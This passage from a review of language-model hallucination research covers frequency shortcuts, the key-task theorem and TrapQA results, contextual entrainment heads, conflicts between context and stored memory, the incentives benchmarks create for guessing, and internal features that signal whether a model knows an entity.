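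Olmo's training data is public, so Sun and colleagues could check whether these associations came from it. They searched about 400 million documents for each set of trigger tokens and calculated what share of the matching documents also contained the wrong answer. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. The result is good evidence that co-occurrence in training matters, but it comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model. It also doesn't show that the right answer was rarer, which must be true for the theory to explain why the model gave the wrong one.

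Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, followed the competition from layer to layer. In one example from Qwen 3, the "money" sense of an ambiguous word began to compete with the correct "river" sense at layer 15, and by layer 28 the error was settled. In another, "Elon" and "tech" activated "Musk" so strongly that the model missed the less famous Elon Ganor. They scored each prompt by dividing the strength of the links that fit its context by the strength of all active links. A model's average score correlated at −0.863 with its hallucination rate. But they calculated the score in the last layer, just before the output, where weak support for the correct answer is almost the same as an error.

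### The key-task model

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn the role of frequency into a theorem. In their model, a *key* is a cue in the prompt, and a *task* is what the language model does in response to it. The language model implicitly weighs different key-task pairs and combines their predictions. For a prompt z, let (k\*, t\*) be the pair that leads to the correct answer y\*, and let (k_s, t_s) be a *shortcut* that leads to the wrong answer y_s. If π(k, t) is how common a pair is in the training data, then:

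P(y_s | z) / P(y\* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k\*, t\*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y\* | z; k\*, t\*)] ≳ 1

The sign ≳ means "at least approximately". The first fraction on the right compares how common the two pairs are, and the second compares how strongly each leads to its answer. If the shortcut is five times as common and both lead to their answers equally strongly, the wrong answer is about five times as likely as the right one.

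A model can retrieve the wrong fact because it follows the wrong cue in a question. Hu and colleagues asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many recommended walking. Short distances usually go with walking in training data, but the important cue here is "car wash", because the car has to be there. This could also count as an omitted step, since the model doesn't check whether its plan would get the car washed.

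A model can also retrieve the wrong task. One prompt describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and gives two choices, Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The model may still answer "Einstein", because texts about special relativity nearly always connect it with him and rarely say who didn't formulate it.

These examples are plausible, but the theorem adds little support, because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two keys after reading a prompt are

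(odds before the prompt) × (how much better the prompt fits one key than the other).

Hu and colleagues assume that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates, even though the words "did not formulate" are there to shift it towards Fermi. This assumption sets the second factor to 1, so only the training frequencies remain. The researchers define the shortcut as the more frequent pair and assume that it leads to its answer at least as strongly as the correct pair does. Together, these choices make both fractions in the theorem at least 1.

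According to Hu and colleagues, the assumption describes keys that rarely appeared together in training, so the model never learned how one affects the other. If the keys did appear together, the model may have learned which one matters in which context. The assumption then fails, because the model can use the prompt to choose between them. Einstein and Fermi appear together in many histories of physics, so the theorem may not cover even the paper's own example.

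An extension in the appendix is more convincing because it lets the prompt raise or lower each pair's weight by up to a factor of B. Even if the prompt divides the shortcut's weight by B and multiplies the correct pair's by B, the shortcut still dominates if it is more than B² times as common in training as the correct pair. With B = 3, that means more than nine times as common. However, Hu and colleagues couldn't measure B or the training frequencies for the commercial models they tested.

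### Similar scientists, one decisive fact

Hu and colleagues' two tests, together called TrapQA, are informative even without the theorem. For the first, Scientist QA, they selected the pairs with the most similar profiles from 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fitted both people, followed by a fact that ruled one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The candidates are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the answer is Witten.

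The test has 2,925 questions. In the main version, the model gets only the two names and the description. In a second version, it also gets both profiles. In separate conversations, the researchers asked two yes/no questions, called *probes*, about the decisive fact, such as whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. They tested four model families without web search, each in one configuration with less reasoning and one with more.

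| Model and reasoning | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles | Share of names-only errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 0% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 0% | 78.08% |
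| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 0% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 0% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 0% | 53.00% |

Claude with low reasoning made 699 errors, and it answered both probes correctly on 424 of those questions (about 61%). Few of these can be lucky guesses. The correct answers to each pair of probes are one "yes" and one "no", so blind guessing would get both right about as often as both wrong, and Claude got both wrong on only nine of the questions it missed. Mistakes in the Wikipedia-based profiles can't explain these cases either, because a model that had the right fact where the profile had a wrong one would also have failed the probe.

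The models could also compare candidates when given the facts. With profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors. The difficulty therefore lies in recalling and applying the decisive fact when the rest of the description fits both people. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem outside science. GPT-5.2 gave wrong answers to 11.4% of their 1,500 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

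Models seem to choose the wrong candidate partly because they fail to rule that person out. In all eight configurations, when a model failed just one of the probes, it made more errors if that probe was about the wrong candidate than if it was about the right one. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rate was 46% in the first case and 32% in the second.

Hu and colleagues found that models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one, as measured by the length, views and external links of each candidate's Wikipedia page. This was true in every configuration. Claude with low reasoning, for example, made errors on 17% of these questions and 34% of the others. These results don't fit the simplest version of the frequency explanation, in which models just prefer the more common name. Hu and colleagues suggest that the important associations are more specific,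 such as between a person and an award or a university. That fits the work of Sun and colleagues, but nobody has counted those associations in the training data in this case.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what happened inside the models. In Claude, a strong association may have overridden the decisive fact, which would be wrong retrieval. Claude may also have given a name without checking the last sentence of the description, which would be an omitted step. Errors fell from 23.9% to 6.2% with more reasoning, which is compatible with both explanations.

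The second part of TrapQA, Real-Life Constrained QA, has 500 questions about everyday choices, each with two options. In one question, maintenance staff want to read a mower's serial plate and try a new key in its fuel cap, and the user asks whether to drive the mower to them or walk there without it. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model got 36.4% of the 500 questions wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%. At least one of the four models failed on 211 questions.

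Here the prompt contains the decisive information, so these errors can't come from a missing biographical fact. They show that a tempting option can lead a model to violate a requirement in the prompt, but no separate probes test whether the model understood that requirement. A model that recommends walking to the maintenance staff without the mower may have followed a familiar association, or it may never have checked whether the staff needed it.

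## How does unrelated text change which fact is recalled?

Unrelated text before a question can also change which stored fact the model recalls. Researchers have traced two ways this happens. In *contextual entrainment*, a word becomes more likely just because it appeared earlier in the context. In *class-based misgeneralisation*, the model answers the question with a fact about something in the unrelated text.

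### Words that gain probability by appearing

Niu and colleagues put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before questions like what colour mangoes are on the inside. They compared the word's logit with its logit when the prompt contained only the question. Such words normally have a 0.001% to 0.1% probability of being the next word, but appearing once in the context could make them 10 to 100 times more likely. The effect occurred in all five models tested, including one trained to follow instructions.

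Even after a hundredfold increase, "Promotion" would rarely be the model's answer. The boost matters more for a word that already fits the blank. For example, the single word "Asia" before a question about which continent Greece is on distracted Llama-3.1-8B.

Researchers already knew that *induction heads* continue repeated sequences. If the context contains "A B" and later "A" again, these heads raise the logit of "B". Entrainment, by contrast, makes "B" more probable even when "A" does not appear again.

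To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues had to search for groups, since heads can work together. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, far too many to test every combination. They used *differentiable masking*, which gives each head a switch that multiplies its output by 1 or 0. Training needs small adjustments, but a switch has no position between on and off. So they gave each head an adjustable score, added random noise to it and rounded the result to 0 or 1 when they ran the model. When they calculated the adjustments, they treated the rounding as a smooth curve. Training then minimised

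(logit of the distracting word − logit of the correct word) + λ × (approximate share of heads switched off).

The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the group small. For questions about capital cities, the search found 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. One test prompt falsely stated that Germany's capital is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the model's second and fourth most likely words. With the 36 heads switched off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. The averages for all the test questions about capitals show the same pattern:

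| | Question alone | With distracting sentence | With distracting sentence, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word's lead over the distracting word (in logits) | 10.76 | 7.69 | 13.20 |
| Average rank of the distracting word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,290 |

Switching the heads off had little effect on other abilities. Performance on spelling correction and translation from examples fell by at most 3%.

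However, the correct word had an average rank of 1.00 in all three conditions, so entrainment shifted the logits in this test without making the model choose a wrong capital. With a distracting sentence, the correct word's average logit lead over the distracting word was smaller for other kinds of fact, at 0.97 for the inside colour of fruit and 1.07 for the names of constellations. The distracting word therefore probably had the higher logit on many individual questions.

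### One set of heads or many?

Niu and colleagues searched separately for entrainment heads for each of 15 kinds of fact and found between 30 and 110 each time. The heads differed from one kind of fact to another, so the researchers concluded that they are specific to a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. This would make them hard to use as a remedy, because a real context mixes many kinds of fact.

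Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, revise that conclusion. They used the same model and 19 kinds of relation, and put true but distracting sentences before the questions, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before a question about China. Besides the separate searches, they ran one search on a mixture of all the relations, and they kept the 80 highest-ranked heads from each search.

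On average, the mixed group shared about 33 heads with each separate group, whereas random groups of this size would share about six. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 mixed heads appeared in at least one of the 19 separate searches. That is less striking, because about 63 of 80 random heads would too.

The mixed group also worked slightly better. Zheng and Shi scored each group by dividing the improvement in the correct word's lead by the amount the distracting sentence had taken away, so 1 means full recovery. The mixed group averaged 1.46 and the separate groups 1.40, while heads that rarely turned up in the separate searches scored only 0.08. These scores cover only the roughly three-quarters of test prompts where the distracting sentence did measurable harm. The mixed group also did less damage to ordinary recall, perhaps because a search on one relation also picks up heads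 the model needs to recall that kind of fact.

### Whole sentences and larger models

A small increase in one word's probability might have little effect on a long answer, or the effect might accumulate. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more likely a model is to write a whole sentence after seeing it in the context. In one example, they put "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in. Across six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average log-probability per token of the repeated sentence rose by about 2, which makes each token roughly seven times as likely on average.

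Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely and counted the correct answers, in percent:

| Model | Question alone | After a true sentence about another subject | After a false sentence about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
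| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

*Base* models, which have only learned to continue text, lost far more accuracy than *instruction-tuned* models, which developers have trained further to answer requests. Results from base models therefore probably overstate the loss of accuracy that a chatbot's users would see.

Larger models are not simply more or less prone to entrainment. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that the boost E to the distracting word's logit follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

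E(N) = a · N^b

The exponent b depends on the kind of context. After a false statement about the fact being recalled, b is −0.33, so a model with ten times as many parameters boosts the false word about half as much. After a random word, b is +0.22, so the same increase in size raises the boost by about two-thirds. Between the smallest and largest models, the boost fell from 9.69 to 2.30 for false statements and rose from 0.82 to 1.97 for random words. The older Pythia models showed the same pattern.

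Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying and at rejecting claims that contradict what they have stored. A random word makes no claim, so only copying has an effect. This explanation is plausible, but they did not look for the two processes inside the models.

Liu and Chu's results only partly agree with those of Kukreja and colleagues. In newer model families with up to 72 billion parameters, entrainment to true sentences also weakened with size, but entrainment to false ones rose slightly. This may be because the studies scored different things. Kukreja and colleagues scored only the false answer, whereas a full sentence such as "Tokyo is part of France" consists mostly of words that a model can repeat without accepting the claim.

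Liu and Chu also found that sentences on a similar topic became more probable even though they were not in the prompt. This effect increased with model size in every family. Larger models therefore seem to take more from a context than its exact words.

### A fact about the wrong thing

*Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied errors in which the wrong answer does not appear in the context. Llama-3 completes "The original language of *A Secret* was" with "French". When the prompt first mentions that Honda produces the Honda Civic, the model answers "Japanese" instead.

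Cheng and colleagues propose that the model combines the class of answer the question calls for, here a language, with several facts it has stored about the Honda Civic, such as its country and the year it first appeared. The class "language" makes the country relevant, and "language" plus "Japan" gives "Japanese". If the class were a place, the same sentence would favour "Japan".

This is wrong retrieval because a fact about the Honda displaces the one about *A Secret*. It also fits the additive account of recall, since "Japanese" can get one boost for being a language and another for its link with the Honda.

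To measure how often context changes an answer, the researchers took 27,600 questions about 39 kinds of fact and put 3,900 unrelated sentences before each question, one at a time, for a total of about 106 million prompts. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but 38.3% of its answers changed. Mistral's accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.3%, and 48.0% of its answers changed. Accuracy doesn't reflect most of these changes, because it stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another, and newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

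Cheng and colleagues called an answer *context-based* if it was among the model's top three with the added sentence but not among its top ten without it. For Llama-3, the top answer was context-based in about a quarter of prompts. Of 500 context-based answers that the researchers checked by hand, 81.6% used a recognisable feature of the added sentence, 84.4% belonged to the class the question called for, and 71.0% did both.

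The 71% figure fits the hypothesis but is weaker support than it seems, because about 69% of the answers would have both properties by chance if the two were unrelated (0.816 × 0.844). The figure shows that both properties are common, but not that the class selects the feature. The evidence from inside the models matters more for that claim.

### Two competing circuits

Researchers can apply a model's final step to the numbers in an earlier layer to see which word would rank highest there. When Cheng and colleagues did this, words for the class, such as "languages", ranked highest in the middle layers, and specific languages replaced them only in later layers. The model therefore seems to determine the kind of answer before the specific answer.

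They next looked for the source of each candidate, using the noise-and-restore method that Meng and colleagues applied to GPT-2 XL. This revealed two routes to the last position in the prompt:

- **The query circuit** carries information about *A Secret*. It starts at about layer 8 of 32, and its effect on the answer grows after layer 16.
- **The context circuit** carries information about the Honda. It starts at layer 17, and its effect grows after layer 24.

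Both circuits were active whichever answer won, but their strength differed. When the context-based answer won, restoring the context circuit shifted the balance between the two answers by up to 2.28 in log-probability, compared with 1.10 for the query circuit. When the question's own answer won, the figures were 1.25 for the context circuit and 1.37 for the query circuit.

Cheng and colleagues used an *attention knockout* to test whether the competition decides the answer. They stopped the last position from attending to the added sentence in layers 17 and 24 only. On 465 of 1,000 prompts where the model had given a context-based answer, it switched to an answer that the question alone would suggest. The average probability of the context-based answers fell by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 when the researchers blocked two random layers. Blocking attention to the question instead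 made the model switch to the context-based answer on 225 of another 1,000 prompts.

The knockout is good evidence that these layers help cause the errors. But more than half of the context-based answers did not change, so the added sentence must also act through other layers. Switching to the answer that the question alone suggests is not necessarily a correction, because that answer can be wrong too.

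All the models in this study are older base models from the Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia families. Size made little difference. A context-based answer came first in about 24% of prompts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, almost the same share as for the 8-billion version. Instruction tuning may matter more, given how much it reduced the losses that Liu and Chu measured.

### When the context contradicts memory

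The sentence about the Honda doesn't contradict anything the model knows about *A Secret*. The competition is more direct when the context states a different answer to the question itself. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the same fact. The models had between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. The questions came from a dataset called ParaConflict and covered six relations:

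| Relation | Answers from memory, average of 31 models | Correlation between model size and answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | 58% | +0.43 |
| World capital | 30% | +0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | +0.80 |
| Book's author | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company's founder | 7% | +0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 7% | +0.77 |

Larger models answered from memory more often for every relation, partly because small models have stored fewer of the facts. When the prompt contained no false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the books' authors correctly. So when they repeated a false author from the prompt, they had no correct answer to recall instead. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall at least 85% of them.

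Size is also a poor predictor of how often any single model answers from memory. With the standard wording of the question, Qwen3-14B never gave the capital from memory, and Qwen3-32B did so only 2.1% of the time. When Fouilhé and colleagues kept the same false statements but replaced the questions with unfinished sentences such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", both models answered from memory about 95% of the time. Further training had no consistent effect either. It made the Qwen3 models rely less on memory on average, and the instruction-tuned Ministral models rely on it more.

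Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text to continue, without chat formatting. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested chat models on 450 questions about facts of varying fame. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a single contradicting sentence 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models first gave their own answer and then saw the same sentence as a new source.

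In this second setting, all five models tested accepted contradictions of obscure facts more often than contradictions of famous ones. Llama 4 Maverick did so for 84.6% of the least popular third of facts and 53.8% of the most popular third. Again, some of the obscure facts may never have been in the model's memory.

Popularity may matter less than whether a fact changes over time. The keynote paper *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that changeable and disputed facts were the hardest to override with context, and that this predicted the outcome better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a fact's database entry, but those questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film. If changeable facts are harder to override, then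 context is least effective for the facts that most need updating.

### When the context should win

A model should let news override what it remembers. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, Argentina were men's football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. But such an update has the same form as a false claim that someone has planted in a web page.

The right choice also depends on the task. If a model is told to answer only from a document, the document's claim is the correct answer, even if it is false. The five models Jeripity Venkata tested followed the contradicting sentence almost every time under this instruction. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, and only these cases are clearly errors.

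Many tests of conflict between a prompt and a model's memory don't tell the model which to follow. If a prompt states that Poland's capital is London and then asks for Poland's capital, "London" is factually wrong but a sensible answer to the prompt. The model has also copied that answer from the context rather than retrieved the wrong fact from memory. A high rate of answers from the context therefore can't be read as an error rate.

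Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, measured the average difference between four models' internal activations for a question alone and for the same question after a contradicting passage. They then steered the models by adding or subtracting this difference. On a set of questions with altered passages, adding it made Gemma-2-9B answer from memory 80.9% of the time, up from 32.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B 56.8% of the time, up from 33.7%. Subtracting it made the models answer from memory less often.

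Lou and colleagues then used the same steering on tasks where the prompt contains the information the model needs, such as retrieved documents, long conversation histories or explicit rules. Steering towards the context improved performance on all three kinds of task. The models had been underusing the information in their prompts, so steering them towards memory to block false claims would probably make them worse at these tasks.

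### What copying does not explain

Entrainment explains why a word in the context becomes more likely, but it does not fully explain several results. "Japanese" does not appear in the sentence about the Honda. "Berlin" was absent from the prompt that gave Germany's capital as Moscow, yet it ranked above "Moscow" when the question was about Nigeria. Switching off the entrainment heads made both cities less likely, so even these heads may do more than copy words.

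The accuracy figures also suggest that entrainment does not cause most of the errors. In Liu and Chu's experiments on switching off attention heads, a true but irrelevant sentence reduced average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Switching off a separate group of heads for each relation removed almost all of the entrainment but raised accuracy only to 62.1%. Switching off a smaller group shared across relations halved the entrainment and raised accuracy to 64.5%. Switching off the separate groups also lowered accuracy by 6.8 points when there was no distracting sentence, so damage from the method explains part of the missing recovery, but not all of it.

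Unrelated text can also change how strongly a model responds to other parts of the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a passage of about 128 tokens on plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. The share of answers taken from the false statement rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but fell by 28 points in Qwen3-4B. The passage named no country or city, so copying words from it could not have caused either change.

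Models can recall facts less accurately even when the context contains no competing answer. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared direct questions with ones that named the subject only in an earlier sentence. For example, a person with an invented name travels to a country on business, and the question is which official language that person should use on the paperwork. The model has to connect the person with the country before it can recall the country's official language. Across nine models and five languages, accuracy was generally lower on these indirect questions. It fell most for relations such as capitals and company headquarters and hardly at all for continents, possibly because there are so few continents.

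*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) found that nonsense words can change some models' answers, even when the words share almost nothing with the question or the answer. This is the hardest result to explain as copying, because such words give a model no answer to copy and no stored fact to use. How they change the answers is still unknown.

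## Why does a model invent a fact instead of saying it does not know?

Models first learn to write by predicting text, and a writer who begins "The tower was completed in" almost always goes on to give a year. A model may therefore give a year for a small-town water tower even if it never learned the date. Developers can later teach a model to say it does not know, which researchers call *abstention*, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for it.

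### Why errors on rare facts are expected

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this early training, called *pretraining*, would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training data were true. Their proof links writing to judging. Any language model can serve as a judge of statements if it accepts those whose probability is above a threshold. Suppose that half the statements it judges are true and half are random errors. Then:

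error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − (number of valid responses / number of possible errors) − δ

A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 possible errors, so the middle term is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is, roughly how far its probabilities differ from the frequencies in real text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because correcting such a mismatch improves the model's predictions. If nothing in the training data reveals someone's birthday, the judge can do no better than chance, so its error rate is 1/2 and the lower limit on the writing error is close to 1.

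How often a model invents a fact depends on how many facts are rare. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next item sampled will be new is about equal to the share of items in the sample so far that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of further questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

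The full theorem is weaker than that for small collections of facts. With s for the share of facts that appear once, E for the number of possible errors and N for the number of training examples, it states that with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

When s is 20% and N is one million, the lower limit is only 7.7%, even if δ is zero. When N is 100 million, it rises to 18%.

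A model can avoid inventing facts despite the theorem. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise writes "I don't know" makes no such errors. The theorem allows this because the program is badly calibrated. Real text contains far more than its few answers. Later training can move a language model in the same direction.

### When does a guess pay?

Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for models still guessing after this later training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

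Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, so a guess pays whenever p is above k/(1 + k). The table gives the expected score at four levels of confidence:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
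| 20% | +0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| **A guess pays above** | **0%** | **50%** | **75%** | **90%** |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, even a birthday is worth guessing at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If two models each know 60 of 100 answers, and one abstains on the rest while the other guesses and gets 4 more right, the guesser has the higher accuracy, 64% to 60%. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the guesser would score 28 and the abstaining model 60.

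Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold matters because a model can't choose sensibly between answering and abstaining without information about the penalty for an error.

Telling a model not to guess may not stop it from inventing a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The scoring argument explains why developers have little incentive to prevent such answers, but it is not an experiment and doesn't show how much less models would fabricate if benchmarks changed.

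### How a model recognises a name

A model needs some internal sign that it lacks a fact to abstain at the right moment. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one such sign in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

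They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that expresses the numbers inside a model as a few active *features* from a large set. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Some features responded almost only to known names, and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four types. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature became active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the invented "Turquoise Submarine". These features were clearest in the middle layers, starting at about layer 9.

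Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the features affect abstention. They took 100 questions about unknown names and strengthened one feature at a time in the chat version of the model:

- With the unknown-name feature strengthened, the model declined to answer almost every question. It also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player.
- With the known-name feature strengthened, it declined slightly less often. Asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, it normally declined, but now it invented an answer.
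- When the researchers changed the weights so that no component could produce the unknown-name signal, the model declined far less often.

The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also had to add a signal about twice the size of the numbers already there, so the experiments don't show how much the features matter at their normal strength.

The unknown-name feature acts partly through the attention heads that extract facts about a subject. It makes these heads attend less to the name, even when the model has learned the name well. The feature therefore weakens recall as well as making the model more likely to decline to answer.

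Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. That later training apparently repurposed a signal the model already had.

### When a familiar name leads to an invention

Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku found that when the text has the form of a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, which makes an apology more likely. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name triggers the suppression and the model answers "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger it, so the model replies that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

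This design fails when the model knows a name but not the fact it is asked for. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the known-name features, which weakened the default refusal. Once the model had begun to answer, a well-known paper in his field was a plausible choice. When the researchers suppressed the known-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. They also made the model invent an answer to the question about Batkin by strengthening the known-answer features. It named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

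This account of the circuit is incomplete. Strengthening the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the changes that did work had to be much larger than the features' usual activity.

A model can also recognise a name but have false information stored about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that extends this work to several languages, reports that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering with the name features still works on that false answer. So these features can indicate that the model has stored something about the tower, but not whether it is correct.

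### Do models detect their own fabrications?

Researchers disagree about what a model's internal signals reveal. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that these signals reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences about facts from the Wikidata database. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called the error *associated* with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

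A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago makes an associated error, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text. It makes an unassociated error if it says that Brenda Johnston, a person it has no information about, was born in Portland.

They then tried to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. Some of their methods used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside the model. The results below are for Llama and are measured in AUROC, the chance that a method gives a random error a higher error score than a random correct answer. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

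| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers at the last position (probe) | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Numbers at the subject's name (probe) | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name (probe) | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Associated errors look much like correct recall, which makes them harder to detect than unassociated errors. For the same reason, training the model to abstain worked on only 33% of associated errors, compared with 82% of unassociated ones. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes overall and about 29% of its mistakes on the most popular subjects, where users may be least inclined to check.

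The size of the gap is partly due to how errors were labeled. An error counted as associated only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, so the group contains the hardest cases. But the attention test doesn't guarantee that associated errors will resemble correct answers in other tests. They again responded like correct answers when the researchers disrupted the numbers at the subject's name or at the last position.

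In *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that models detect uncertainty but fail to act on it. They compared 500 factual questions that models usually get right with 2,000 impossible questions, such as ones with a false premise. They also included obscure or misleading questions, which models answered with 20–30% accuracy. In every model, the numbers for the harder questions were separate from those for the easy ones. The numbers for the harder questions also varied in 1.3 to 1.6 times as many independent ways in the three language models with full results, although the paper's summary gives a factor of 2 to 3.

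To test whether this signal could make a model abstain, Ruscio and Thompson trained a probe to recognise the harder questions. They then connected its output directly to the logit of a word such as "unsure". In two base models with 3 billion parameters, refusals rose from 0% to 100% in one and 99.75% in the other.

This result is less impressive than it looks. The models had never been trained to decline questions, so the starting rate of 0% is expected. The researchers could also set the strength of the connection, and a strong enough push towards "unsure" might make the models refuse easy questions too, for which they report no refusal rate.

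Both papers can be right because they measured different things. Ruscio and Thompson separated easy questions from hard or impossible ones, while Cheang and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones to the same kinds of question. A model might detect that a question is obscure or has a false premise but not that the answer "Chicago" is wrong. Kim and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They define confabulation as an error that persists under rewording, and they found that methods that read internal states detected confabulations better than errors that rewording could correct.

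Fabricated recall about an unfamiliar subject therefore seems to leave an internal trace that can be used to detect it, while wrong retrieval often doesn't, because the model is recalling something. Inventions about familiar people may be just as hard to detect as wrong retrievals, since the name still activates stored associations. Cheang and colleagues didn't test whether the model knew the right answer, so their associated errors could include both wrong retrievals and inventions.

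### Does the uncertainty reach the output?

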